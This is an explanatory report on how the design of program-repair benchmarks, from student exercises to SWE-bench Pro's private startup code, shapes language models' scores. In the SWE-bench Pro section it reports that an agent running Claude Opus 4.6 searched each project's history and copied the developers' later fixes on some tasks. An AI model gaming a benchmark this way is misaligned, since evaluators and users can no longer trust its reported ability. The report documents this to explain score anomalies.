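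The programmers' inexperience could raise or lower scores. Beginners' mistakes follow patterns that a model may have seen many times. MacNeil and colleagues use another dataset, from 900 students writing loops over arrays, in which 65% of the off-by-one errors involved reading past the end of the array. But a beginner's program can contain several faults or follow a wrong plan, and Le Goues et al. did not filter out such programs.

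Le Goues et al. kept duplicate programs because they wanted the dataset to reflect how often beginners make each mistake. Evaluators who use all 998 programs therefore count common mistakes many times. If those mistakes are easy for models, the score rises.

Durieux and Monperrus (2016), in *IntroClassJava*, removed the duplicates, which left 450 programs, and wrote a tool to translate them into Java. They kept the 297 whose translation compiled and behaved like the original on the tests. The third they dropped is not a random sample, because the translation repaired some of the bugs. In C, a variable that the programmer forgot to set contains whatever was in memory, but in the Java version it starts at zero. The tool also wraps each number in an object because Java has no pointers, so `k = i` becomes `k.value = i.value`. Few Java programmers write like that, which may lower a model's score.

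### Contest submissions

To build ConDefects, Wu and Zhang started from a contestant's final accepted answer on AtCoder. They worked backwards through that person's earlier submissions, looking for a rejected one with a single faulty statement. About 56,000 accepted answers yielded 2,879 bugs, 1,254 in Java and 1,625 in Python. The set leaves out contestants who never solved the problem and those whose failed attempts needed larger changes.

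Small repairs are generally easier for models, so this filter should raise scores. But a bug in a nearly correct program can be hard to find. Wu and Zhang tried a standard formula for locating faults, which ranks statements higher if failing tests run them more often than passing tests do. It ranked the faulty statement first in 5.7% of the contest programs and 14.7% of the Defects4J bugs they tried. One likely reason is that most tests of a short program run most of its lines, so passing and failing tests run mostly the same statements. A language model may not have the same trouble, because it reads the code instead of counting test runs.

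Evaluators can also select ConDefects bugs by date and difficulty. A problem's difficulty is the AtCoder rating at which a contestant has an even chance of solving it. Wu and Zhang call problems below 400 easy and those above 1,300 hard, and the hardest is rated 3,581. A ConDefects score therefore depends on the difficulty range the evaluators chose.

Sun and colleagues, whose study supplied the DeepSeek-Coder figures, randomly picked one failed submission for each problem in each programming language. Easy problems attract more contestants and presumably more failed attempts, so this method gives them less weight than using every bug would. This probably lowers the score.

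Sun et al. include only single-function bugs. This makes the large-project sets easier but has little effect on small programs, because a student exercise often has only one function and a ConDefects bug lies in one statement.

*Codeflaws*, by Tan, Yi and colleagues, presents the CodeFlaws dataset of 3,902 bugs from 1,284 problems on the contest site Codeforces. The programs average 36 lines. Each bug comes with a small set of tests for the repair tool to use, averaging three, and a held-out set for checking the result, averaging 40. An evaluator who graded patches with only the small set would accept many wrong ones. That could be one reason GPT-3.5 scored far higher on CodeFlaws in one study than the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 did in another.

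### Puzzles and inserted bugs

The bugs in QuixBugs were puzzles for experienced programmers, though researchers often group them with student programs. From 2011 to 2013, the search company Quixey offered $100 to anyone who could repair a short program within one minute. Each program implemented a classic algorithm and had a bug on a single line. Lin, Koppel and colleagues collected 40 of these Python programs for *QuixBugs* and translated them into Java by hand, keeping each bug on one line.

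Two features of the challenge raise scores. The puzzle-setters chose bugs that a person could fix in a minute. The algorithms, such as quicksort, also appear in many textbooks and code repositories, so a model can reproduce the correct version from memory without working out what is wrong.

The original QuixBugs tests were also weak. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, found that five of the Java programs did not compile, three had wrong expected values, and nine had tests that printed the output without checking it. They corrected these problems and supplied 259 tests. They then ran five repair tools from before the era of language models, which produced 64 plausible patches. Further checks showed that 33 were wrong, so a QuixBugs score based only on the supplied tests could be much too high.

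Other small-program sets contain bugs that someone inserted into working code, sometimes with a language model. MacNeil and colleagues asked GPT-4 to insert bugs into Java programs. When it had no further guidance, 69% of the bugs it inserted were outside the 18 kinds in the student data. Part of this mismatch arises because the list of kinds leaves out general logic errors, which students certainly make. But GPT-4 also inserted few of the most common student mistakes, such as mismatched parentheses, which made up only 5% of its bugs. It often added a comment identifying the bug. These comments give away the answer and raise the score unless the dataset's creators remove them.

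### How much information 297 similar programs provide

IntroClass-Java has 297 bugs from six exercises, or about 50 per exercise. If a model handles the exercise on computing a median well, it will probably fix many of the faulty programs written for it, so each additional bug from that exercise reveals less about the model than a bug in an unrelated program would.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. For groups of equal size,

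design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of bugs per exercise and *ρ* is the correlation between results on bugs from the same exercise. A correlation of 0 means that two bugs from one exercise are no more alike than any other two, while a correlation of 1 means that the model always fixes either all the bugs in an exercise or none of them.

If we assume a correlation of 0.1, with 297 ÷ 6 = 49.5 bugs per exercise, the design effect is 1 + 48.5 × 0.1 = 5.85. The 297 bugs carry as much information as about 51 independent ones (297 ÷ 5.85).

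DeepSeek-Coder, for example, scored 45.5% on the 297 C programs in Sun et al.'s study. If the bugs were independent, the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance, would be 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by the square root of 5.85 raises it to 7.0 points, which widens the usual 95% range around the score from 40% to 51% to about 32% to 59%.

The groups also differ greatly in size. Durieux and Monperrus list 89 programs for the letter-grade exercise and 75 for one that prints the digits of a number, but only 13 for counting syllables and 11 for computing a checksum. The first two exercises supply more than half of the bugs. Unequal groups make the design effect larger because most bugs belong to a big group. The table below repeats the calculation with these group sizes and several possible correlations, assuming the C programs are divided among the exercises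 in the same way.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent bugs | Standard error of a 45.5% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 297 | 2.9 points |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 69 | 6.0 points |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 39 | 7.9 points |
| 0.3 | 20.7 | 14 | 13.1 points |

This uncertainty weakens some of the comparisons between student and large-project bugs. StarCoder's repair rate was 5.1 points higher on IntroClass-Java than on Defects4J, a gap that chance could easily produce at a correlation of 0.1. DeepSeek-Coder's rate was 22.6 points higher, which chance is still unlikely to explain. Many Defects4J bugs also come from the same project, but two bugs in a large library usually have less in common than two attempts at the same short exercise.

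This affects contest sets much less. CodeFlaws has about three bugs per problem, and Sun et al.'s selection from ConDefects has only one per language. DeepSeek-Coder's 22.6% on the 563 Java contest bugs has a standard error of about 1.8 points. QuixBugs has no repeated exercises, but it is so small that each program counts for 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini's 87.5% on it has a standard error of about 5 points.

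### Do short, self-contained programs flatter models?

Nearly everything a model needs to repair a student or contest program is in one short file, and no other code depends on that file. This should raise scores. Chen and colleagues tested the effect with GeneBench, their tool for making small Python programs more complex.

For bug repair, they used 164 short exercises from the HumanEval benchmark and 100 from ClassEval, which asks for a whole class (a group of related functions). They inserted the same bugs into the simple and complicated versions of each program, always in statements that both versions shared. For instance, they changed a comparison operator or swapped true and false. The models also received a description of what the program should do, along with passing and failing tests. Because the bug and the task stayed the same, the added code is the most likely cause of any drop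 in score.

| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, rewritten | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, rewritten | Selected SWE-bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 46.3% | 16.5% | 19% | 5% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79.9% | 50.6% | 51% | 38% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.8% | 38% | 21% | 47.9% |
| o4-mini | 95.7% | 73.2% | 45% | 35% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 48% | 45% | 48.4% |
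| Average of all 13 models | 66.4% | 45.3% | 32.1% | 20.6% | 17.6% |

The models lost an average of 35.8% of their original repair rate on HumanEval and 41.5% on ClassEval. Their average repair rates fell by 21 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

The effect varied widely between models. StarCoder2 lost well over half of its repairs. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost only 3.9% on HumanEval and 6.3% on ClassEval. Most of the 13 models are older and weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which dates from 2025, so the averages probably overstate the effect on current models. Complexity also reversed the order of two models, with o4-mini 12 points ahead of GPT-4o on the original HumanEval programs but 4 points behind on the rewritten ones.

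Chen and colleagues conclude that the rewritten programs can stand in for real ones because the average repair rates are close to the average on 94 SWE-bench tasks with small fixes. The averages are close for ClassEval but not for HumanEval, and the match does not hold for individual models. GPT-4o fixed 48% of the SWE-bench tasks and 21% of the rewritten ClassEval programs, while a small DeepSeek-Coder model (6.7 billion parameters) fixed 6% and 29%.

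The rewritten programs are also still much simpler than real ones. A program scores 1 on the researchers' complexity scale if it is at least as complex as the average faulty class in SWE-bench on all seven measures. Rewriting raised the average score across their four benchmarks only from 0.08 to 0.21. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the effect would be for code as complex as a large project's.

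In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) use real projects to argue that algorithmic tasks give an "overly optimistic" picture of models. Their tasks ask models to speed up slow code, not fix wrong results. They screened more than 3,000 changes in 30 open-source Java projects and ended up with 65 tasks from four projects, including the messaging system Kafka and the database engine Presto. In each task, developers had made the code measurably faster by changing at most three files.

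Four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted every task three times with each of four prompts. Depending on the model, 57% to 67% of attempts produced a patch that compiled and passed the project's tests, sometimes after the model saw an error message and tried again. Most of these patches made the code faster, but the developers' own changes sped it up more in three of the four projects. On Presto, the developers' average speed-up was 13.4 times, compared with 5.0 times for Gemini with its best prompt. On Kafka, Gemini's best average was slightly higher than the developers'.

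These results do not show how much algorithmic tasks inflate models' scores, because Yi and colleagues did not run the same models on any such tasks. They compare their figures with success rates that other papers reported for other models. Their method also favours the developers, because it includes only tasks on which the developers had succeeded and measures speed with whichever timing test the developers' change did best on.

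When the models in the study received only the code, 59% of their patches addressed something other than the problem the developers had fixed. This fell to 5% when the prompt described the problem. Assignments and contest problems nearly always come with a precise statement of what the program should do, which many bug reports lack. Including that statement in the prompt, which Sun et al. did not do for contest bugs, should therefore raise scores on small-program bugs.

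### Why researchers still use small programs

Small programs are quick to test. When Le Goues and colleagues ran existing repair tools on their two datasets, they allowed one tool up to 60 hours for each large-project bug but only 25 minutes for each IntroClass bug. Faster testing lets evaluators give models more attempts and repeat experiments to see how much the results vary.

Contest sites can also supply far more bugs than large projects. Prenner and Robbes (2023) collected 450,000 pairs of faulty and repaired contest programs in eight languages, with the software to compile and run them. With that many programs, evaluators can match bugs by language, length or size of repair and still have enough left for a precise comparison.

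IntroClass has many versions of each exercise. This is a weakness when one wants a single overall score, but it helps in controlled experiments because researchers can keep the task the same while they vary how many tests a program fails before repair. The dataset also has two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment description, and the researchers built the other to exercise every branch of the reference program. A repair tool can use the first while evaluators keep the second to check its patches independently.

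Contest programs usually come with tests, but these can miss errors. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) describes a study that generated extra tests for 939 contest problems. For 43.1% of the problems, the new tests showed that some previously accepted solutions were wrong. In a bug dataset, such gaps let wrong patches pass. They can also leave a bug undetected in the "repaired" version of a program.

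Contest datasets are also easy to update. AtCoder keeps holding contests, and each one produces new problems, failed attempts and accepted answers with known dates. The newest ConDefects bugs date from September 2023, but evaluators can use the same procedure to collect later ones.

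## Do models score lower on code from real companies?

Models score lower on private company code than on public code, but the gap is much smaller than the leaderboards suggest at first glance. In SWE-bench Pro, which includes code from startups, it is about 5 percentage points for models from 2025 and about 10 points for models from 2026 when the runs are done under similar conditions. The other main evidence is a study at Google, where scores differed by far more than that between bugs reported by people and bugs reported by automated tools, all within the same company.

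### How Google chose its bugs

In January 2025, Rondon and colleagues published a test of whether an agent could repair bugs in Google's private code. They chose the bugs through four rounds of filtering rather than at random from the company's issue tracker, because many bugs there have no test that could check a repair, and others are too hard for a simple agent.

The researchers began with bugs in Google's main code repository that someone had marked as fixed, leaving out those reported by outsiders. Each bug had to match exactly one code change, dated between 26 June and 30 August 2024. They then removed fixes to files that are hard to test, such as web pages and database queries. If a person had reported the bug, the fix also had to change at least one test file, because they needed those tests to check the agent's patch. Automated filters then removed large fixes, reports with screenshots,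 and human-reported bugs that seemed to need long test runs. Finally, the researchers ran the tests before and after each fix, discarded any bug whose tests gave inconsistent results, and read through the remaining bugs.

In this last step, Rondon and colleagues removed bugs whose tests require "magic constants", which are names or pieces of text that nobody could work out from the report or the existing code. For example, if a test checks the exact wording of an error message added by the developer's fix, a good repair with different wording would fail. Deng and colleagues kept such tasks in SWE-bench Pro and added the required name or wording to the task descriptions.

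Most of Google's filters select bugs that are easier to repair or fairer to grade, so the agent would probably fix a smaller share of all the bugs in Google's tracker than of the 178 that passed the filters.

### How Google's bugs differ from open-source bugs

Rondon and colleagues also compared Google's bugs with SWE-bench, the original set of 2,294 tasks from which OpenAI selected SWE-bench Verified. For this comparison, they randomly sampled 2,000 internal bug fixes after the second round of filtering, before applying the limits on fix size and screenshots.

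Google's bug reports gave fewer clues about where to look than SWE-bench's did. About 60% of SWE-bench reports contain at least two words written like names in code, such as `parse_date` or `DateParser`, compared with 18% of Google's. An agent can often find the right file by searching for such a word.

The fixes at Google were also larger. Almost all SWE-bench fixes change fewer than 100 lines, but only about 40% of Google's do. Google's fixes touch up to twice as many files, and the changes within a file are further apart. The most common languages in the Google sample were Java, C++, TypeScript, Kotlin and Python, while SWE-bench has only Python.

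The difference in size may be partly due to how lines were counted. Rondon and colleagues limited fixes in their final test set to 150 lines, explaining that 90% of bug fixes in a broad set of Google's patches fall below that limit. Yet, surprisingly, about 60% of the fixes in the 2,000-bug sample have 100 lines or more. One possible reason is that the fix for every human-reported bug in the sample had to change a test file. If the line counts include those test changes, they make Google's fixes look larger than SWE-bench's, whose reference fixes leave tests out.

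These comparisons suggest that a model would do worse on Google's bugs, but the study did not measure by how much, because the researchers never ran their agent on SWE-bench. The 178 bugs in the final set were also not all harder than open-source ones. Those reported by automated tools were similar in size and spread to the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, while those reported by people were more complex.

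### Bugs reported by people and by tools

The agent in Google's study, Passerine, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. It had five commands, which let it view files, search the code, edit files, run tests and finish. It made 20 attempts at each bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt. The table shows the bugs for which at least one attempt succeeded, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

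| Source of the report | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 20 (25.6%) | 14 (17.9%) |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) |
| Test-order analyser | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) |
| Both kinds of tool together | 100 | 73 (73%) | 43 (43%) |

The agent correctly fixed 43% of the bugs that tools reported and 17.9% of those that people reported. Nearly all of this difference comes from the bugs that sanitizers reported. The agent's fix rate for test-order bugs was only 6 percentage points higher than for human-reported bugs, and this gap could easily be chance because there were so few bugs.

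Test-order bugs also show how much scores can depend on how evaluators check patches. The evaluators reran the tests only in the order that had exposed the problem, so a patch could pass even if the results still depended on test order. Only about a third of the test-order bugs with a plausible patch also had a correct one, compared with 70% for the human-reported bugs. If Google had relied on tests alone, as the SWE-bench family does, test-order bugs would have looked almost as easy as sanitizer bugs.

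The content of the reports probably explains much of the remaining difference. A typical report from the test-order analyser gives the commands for reproducing the failure and names both the failing test and the test that affects it. Rondon and colleagues examined the agent's steps and found that it often started work on a tool-reported bug by running the failing test. On human-reported bugs, it usually had to start by searching and reading code.

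The failed attempts differed even more. When the agent produced no plausible patch, it had edited the right file in 53.8% of attempts at tool-reported bugs and 3.5% of attempts at human-reported bugs. So on human-reported bugs, it nearly always failed before it reached the code that needed repair. It also ran no tests in about two thirds of its failed attempts at human-reported bugs, compared with 1% for tool-reported ones. In one attempt, it tried to print a question asking the user for more context and what type of artifacts were missing, although no user was there to answer.

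The gap between 3.5% and 53.8% is too large for vague reports alone to explain. A test-order report includes a test's name, and Google's filters allowed fixes to test files for this group, so some reports may have practically identified the file to fix. The human-reported bugs also needed larger and more scattered fixes. Rondon and colleagues sensibly recommend that bug trackers prompt people to add the details that tools supply, but they did not test whether adding such details to human reports helped the agent. The best support for their advice is Yi and colleagues' finding that far fewer patches missed the real problem when the prompt included a description of it.

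Bugs from a single company therefore vary in difficulty, and the agent's overall repair rate of 32% at Google depends on how many bugs of each kind the researchers included.

### Public and commercial tasks in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, allows a more direct comparison because the same models attempted both public and private code. Deng and colleagues divided its 1,865 tasks into three subsets:

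| Subset | Tasks | Source | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Tasks and scores published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 startup codebases | Scores published, code private |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Kept private for later checks |

The held-out tasks are meant to detect *overfitting*, which here means that developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. An overfitted model should do noticeably better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones.

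The commercial code came from startups that Scale AI's employees had founded, acquired companies, and codebases that Scale bought from partners. These were young companies that had a connection with Scale or were willing to sell, so their code could be very different from a bank's payment system or Google's shared repository.

The tasks also come with better instructions than most developers get. For every task, people rewrote the original issue or commit message as a clear problem statement, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests would call. This largely removes the problem of vague reports, which seem to have been a major obstacle at Google. The commercial scores therefore measure how well models work on unfamiliar private code when given clear, detailed instructions. An agent that received the startups' original tickets would probably do worse.

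### The effect of turn and spending limits

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scores 42.7% on the public leaderboard and 9.1% on the commercial one. The commercial score is almost four fifths lower, but the two runs had different limits, so the gap may not be due to company code alone.

A *turn* is one step of an agent's work, consisting of a command and its result. More turns let the agent read more files, run more tests and recover from more mistakes. In a note posted with the benchmark's code on 3 October 2025, Deng and colleagues wrote that the runs in their paper stopped at 50 turns or $2 per task. They said these limits held the models back and that they were running new tests with up to 250 turns and no spending cap. Sonnet scored 42.7% on the leaderboard for which they give those looser limits. Its public score under the paper's limits was 17.6%.

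So about 25 of the 34 points that Sonnet seemed to lose on company code came from the change in limits. The table below compares the paper's scores with later public scores from Scale's leaderboard for Deng and colleagues' benchmark.

| Model | Public, up to 250 turns | Public, as in the paper | Commercial, as in the paper | Fall between the paper's two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points |
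| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4o | – | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points |

The models' average score falls from 16.4% on public tasks to 11.1% on commercial ones, a relative drop of about a third. If the tasks were independent, the drops for GPT-5 and Sonnet would be too large to attribute to chance, but the drops for the other three models would not.

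The tasks are not independent, however, because many come from the same repository. Deng and colleagues found public repositories on which every model resolved less than 10% of tasks and others on which some models resolved more than half. The design effect, the same correction as for the repeated exercises in IntroClass, can account for this. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between tasks from one repository, the 731 public tasks provide as much information as about 97 independent ones, and the 276 commercial tasks as much as about 113. The margin of error on GPT-5's 8.4-point fall then grows from about 5 points to about 11. The fall could therefore reflect which repositories were in each set rather than a general difference between public and company code. All five models did worse on the commercial tasks, but they attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered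 all their scores.

The two best models swap places between the public and commercial sets. GPT-5 resolved about four more of the 731 public tasks than Claude Opus 4.1, but about eight fewer of the 276 commercial ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the swap is still a reason for a company not to choose between two closely matched models based on their public scores.

The comparison also assumes that the commercial run had the same limits as the public one, which is likely but not certain. The paper gives a maximum of 200 turns in its settings, but the later note gives 50, and the paper doesn't state a spending cap for the commercial run. If the note applies to all the runs, the comparison is fair. If the commercial run had looser limits, the models scored lower on company code despite that advantage, and the gap under equal limits would be larger than 5 points.

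### Why company code might be harder

Scale has offered two explanations for the lower commercial scores. The paper attributes them to the greater complexity of company codebases, while the leaderboard page of Deng and colleagues stresses that the code is private and that models have not seen it. Either explanation could be right, but so could several others, because the public and commercial sets differ in many ways.

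Scale took the benchmark's public tasks only from projects with *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that AI companies avoid training on such code for legal reasons. If they are right, models have seen neither the public code nor the companies' code, so exposure during training can't explain the gap in scores. Otherwise, exposure may have raised the public scores, and the licences are less effective at keeping code out of training data than they claim.

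Training on an open-source project's code and documentation can also help a model fix bugs whose fixes it has never seen. The model may have learned what the project's main functions do and how its developers handle errors. It has not learned this about a startup's internal libraries. Since nearly all company code is private, models would have the same disadvantage in real company work, so it would not be a flaw in the test.

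Scores on the held-out set would help narrow down the causes of the gap. Its repositories are public, as in the public set, but which tasks were chosen is secret. If models scored as well on held-out tasks as on public ones, but worse on commercial ones, tuning to the published tasks would be an unlikely explanation. If they scored as badly on held-out tasks as on commercial ones, private code might have little to do with the gap. Scale does not plan to put held-out scores on its public leaderboards.

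Models may score lower on the commercial tasks because those tasks need larger fixes. On the public set, models resolved fewer tasks as the number of lines and files in the fix increased. Suppose a model resolves 30% of tasks with small fixes and 10% of tasks with large ones. It would score 20% on a set with equal numbers of each, but only 15% on a set in which three quarters of the fixes are large. That drop would match the average gap in the paper even if private code had no effect. Outsiders can't test this explanation because Deng and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to the public set to avoid leaking the commercial code. Programming language also affects scores on the public set, and outsiders can't test whether it contributes to the gap either.

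Thinner documentation is another possible cause. Deng and colleagues chose public repositories partly for their popularity and describe them as having comprehensive documentation. Popular projects need good documentation because strangers use them, but developers at a small startup can ask each other. An agent working on the startup's code then has to learn more by reading it, which uses up turns. If this is an important cause, rerunning the same models on the commercial set with 250 turns should shrink the gap.

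None of these explanations has clearly better evidence than the others. Differences in task difficulty are worth taking seriously, though, because scores vary so widely between public repositories that a different choice of 11 open-source projects could have moved the public average by as much as the whole gap.

### Newer scores on the commercial set

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. The commercial leaderboard for Deng and colleagues' benchmark has fewer entries and no score that high. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 51.5% when Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, recorded the commercial scores on 14 September 2026.

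As with Sonnet, the result depends on which runs we compare. Four models have both public and commercial scores from the same scaffold, a simple program called mini-swe-agent.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

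These four models score an average of 10.2 points lower on the commercial set than on the public set, about twice the drop in the 2025 paper. But they also solve far more tasks, so they lose a smaller share of their public score, 18% compared with 32% for the earlier models. Measured by the odds of success (tasks solved for each task failed), the gap hardly changed. On average, the odds were about 1.6 times as high on public tasks as on commercial ones in the 2025 paper, and about 1.5 times as high for these four models. These figures do not show whether newer models are closing the gap or falling further behind on company code.

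Older entries on the two leaderboards show much larger drops. Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 45.9% on the public leaderboard to 23.4% on the commercial one, and Gemini 3 Pro drops from 43.3% to 18.0%. These drops resemble Sonnet's misleading one, and tight limits on the commercial runs could have caused them too. The public runs allowed 250 turns, but Morph's copy of the commercial leaderboard does not list the turn limit for each entry. Until Scale publishes those limits, these drops are weak evidence that models score lower on company code.

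The drop looks even larger when the public score comes from the model's developer. OpenAI reported 56.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex with its own scaffold, while Scale measured 41.0% on its public leaderboard and 27.7% on its commercial one. The apparent drop to the commercial score is 29 points from OpenAI's figure and 13 from Scale's.

The rankings changed again in 2026, in the same direction as before. GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points on public tasks and trails it by almost 4 on commercial ones. Anthropic's models may cope better with unfamiliar code, or Opus 4.6 may have looked up some of the fixes. In March 2026, a user of mini-swe-agent reported that the test environments for Deng and colleagues' benchmark contained each project's full history, including the developers' later fix, so an agent could search the history and copy the answer. Opus 4.6 did so on 21 of 100 tasks in that user's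 test. In an audit, the company Datacurve also caught Opus 4.6 looking up fixes but did not flag GPT-5.4.

If the commercial environments also contain the later history, copying could have raised Opus's score there, which would help explain its small drop. If only the public environments contain it, Opus's public score is too high, and its real drop on company code is smaller than 4.8 points. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not disclosed which version of mini-swe-agent produced each score.

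Scale released a revised public set in September 2026, with 642 validated tasks in place of the original 731. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 all resolve about 99% of the revised set on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*. Part of the increase over earlier scores comes from the revision. If the new set is the old one without 89 faulty tasks, a model that solves 99% of the new set but none of the removed tasks would score about 87% on the old one.

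Scale Labs lists no commercial counterpart to the revised set, so the newest models' performance on the startups' code is unknown, as is the number of the 276 commercial tasks that have similar faults. A faulty task can make a correct repair fail, so such faults may account for some of the gap between 51.5% and a perfect score. Now that scores on the public tasks are close to 100%, private tasks would be especially useful for telling the best models apart.

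### From benchmark scores to work inside a company

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) is one of the few studies that compare models on a company's everyday work. It comes from the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron and follows one developer working on the company's internal AI platform for two 28-day periods. In the first, the developer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through the Claude Code agent. In the second, the developer used GLM-5.1 and 5.2, open-weight models from the Chinese company Zhipu, through the Opencode agent. The GLM models ran on Pegatron's own hardware, so the code did not have to leave the company.

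The stronger models of the two pairs had similar scores on SWE-bench Pro, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 62.1% for GLM-5.2, but their results at Pegatron were much further apart. Defect repairs made up 45.9% of the developer's commits with Opus and 74.9% with GLM, although the developer changed a similar amount of code in both periods. Harder work alone does not seem to explain the difference, because when the researchers sorted commits by difficulty, the odds that a commit was a repair were 2.6 to 4.9 times as high with GLM at every level.

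A high share of repair commits means that more of the work went into fixing defects, some of which the agent may have introduced. Unlike a repair rate, it is weak evidence of how likely the agent is to fix a given bug. A benchmark task also ends once the tests pass, whereas at Pegatron a flawed change could cause problems that took several more commits to fix. Small differences in reliability could therefore add up, and a benchmark of separate tasks would not measure this effect.

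The study cannot show that company code caused the larger difference. The developer changed the model and the agent program at the same time, and Peng and colleagues point out that Anthropic designs Claude Code and its models to work together. Pegatron also ran a compressed version of GLM, with most of the model's numbers stored in four bits each, which may have made it less accurate than the version that was benchmarked. The project was also further along in the second period, and later stages of development may involve more repairs whichever model the developer uses. A study of one developer who switched once cannot separate these effects. Assigning the two models to tasks at random, within the same weeks and with the same agent program, would remove most of them.

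## How much does the programming language change the result?

A model's repair rates on matching small programs in two languages usually differ by less than four percentage points. Benchmarks built from real projects show much larger gaps between languages, but the ranking varies, with Java first on some benchmarks and last on others. Much of the apparent effect of language therefore probably comes from the projects chosen to represent each language.

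### The same student bugs in C and Java

IntroClass allows the cleanest comparison because its Java programs are translations of its C programs. Sun and colleagues gave their four models 297 bugs in each language, with the same number of attempts and the same kind of prompt.

| Model | Correct fixes in C | Correct fixes in Java | Bugs with a patch that passed the tests, C | Same, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
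| CodeLlama | 59 (19.9%) | 51 (17.2%) | 65 | 52 |
| LLaMA | 16 (5.4%) | 5 (1.7%) | 17 | 5 |
| StarCoder | 72 (24.2%) | 68 (22.9%) | 77 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 135 (45.5%) | 125 (42.1%) | 143 | 127 |

All four models fixed a slightly larger share of student bugs in C than in Java, by 2.8 points on average. The paper's conclusion that the models "consistently performed better on Java datasets than on C/C++ datasets" holds for its large-project bugs and for precision, but not for the number of student bugs fixed. Java patches that passed the tests were almost always correct, whereas 6% to 9% of the C bugs with a passing patch had no correct one. If passing the tests had been enough to count a bug as fixed, C's average lead would have been 4.1 points.

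This is a *paired design*, in which each bug has a counterpart that differs only in the factor under study. The exercise, the student's mistake, the program's structure and the size of the repair are the same within each pair, so none of these can explain C's small lead.

DeepSeek-Coder fixed ten more bugs in C than in Java, but the difference could still be chance, because the totals don't show how many bugs it fixed in only one language. It may have fixed the same 125 bugs in both languages plus ten more in C, which would be hard to attribute to luck. Or it may have fixed 60 bugs only in C and 50 only in Java, a difference that luck could easily produce.

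The unnatural style of the translated programs may also have lowered the Java scores. The dataset leaves out programs that behaved differently after translation, so we can learn little from the comparison about the memory errors that C allows and Java mostly prevents.

### The same contest problems in Java and Python

The ConDefects comparison is looser because the Java and Python sets cover the same 563 contest problems with different faulty programs. The table gives correct fixes in Java, then in Python, for each of the three prompts that Sun and colleagues tried.

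| Prompt | CodeLlama | LLaMA | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example repair | 50 / 46 | 7 / 9 | 75 / 79 | 127 / 121 |
| No example | 28 / 15 | 1 / 2 | 53 / 54 | 118 / 93 |
| Written analysis of the bug | 43 / 60 | 32 / 32 | 59 / 51 | 63 / 72 |

With the standard one-example prompt, no model's results differ between languages by more than six bugs, or about one percentage point. A real difference of several points could still go unnoticed in a sample this size.

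The prompt strongly affects the comparison. Without an example, DeepSeek-Coder fixed 25 more bugs in Java than in Python, a gap of 4.4 points that is at the edge of what chance could produce. With a written analysis, it fixed nine more in Python. An evaluator who tried only one of these prompts could have reported an advantage for either language.

Contest time limits can create a score gap between languages. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), models wrote solutions to 83 contest problems in both C++ and Python, and nearly all of them scored higher in C++. Python runs more slowly, so a program with the right algorithm can still exceed the time limit. The models were writing new programs, but a correct Python repair could also time out if a benchmark enforces the contest's limits.

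### From Java to C and C++ in large projects

On large-project bugs, the four models' average repair rate was 15.1% on Defects4J (Java) and 3.5% on BugsCpp (C and C++). Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' limited ability to generalise across languages.

That is probably not the whole explanation, because in their other results the same models did slightly better in C than in Java when the bugs matched. Length is another possible cause, as with the 166-line BugsCpp function on which all four models failed. The two datasets also draw on different projects, and nobody has matched their bugs for difficulty. Even within C and C++, GPT-4 fixed most contest bugs but few project bugs in Wang and colleagues' test, so we can infer very little about a score from the language family alone.

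The measured gap between languages also depends on how patches are graded. The share of bugs with a patch that passed the tests fell only from 25% on Defects4J to 21% on BugsCpp, according to a recalculation from the study's counts. The gap became fourfold when people read the patches and rejected about five sixths of the C and C++ repairs.

The programming language may still matter more in large projects than in student exercises. C++ projects use macros, templates and manual memory management, which a beginner's program for finding a median hardly uses. The results on student bugs rule out a large drop in performance for basic C, but they don't rule one out for C++ as experienced teams write it.

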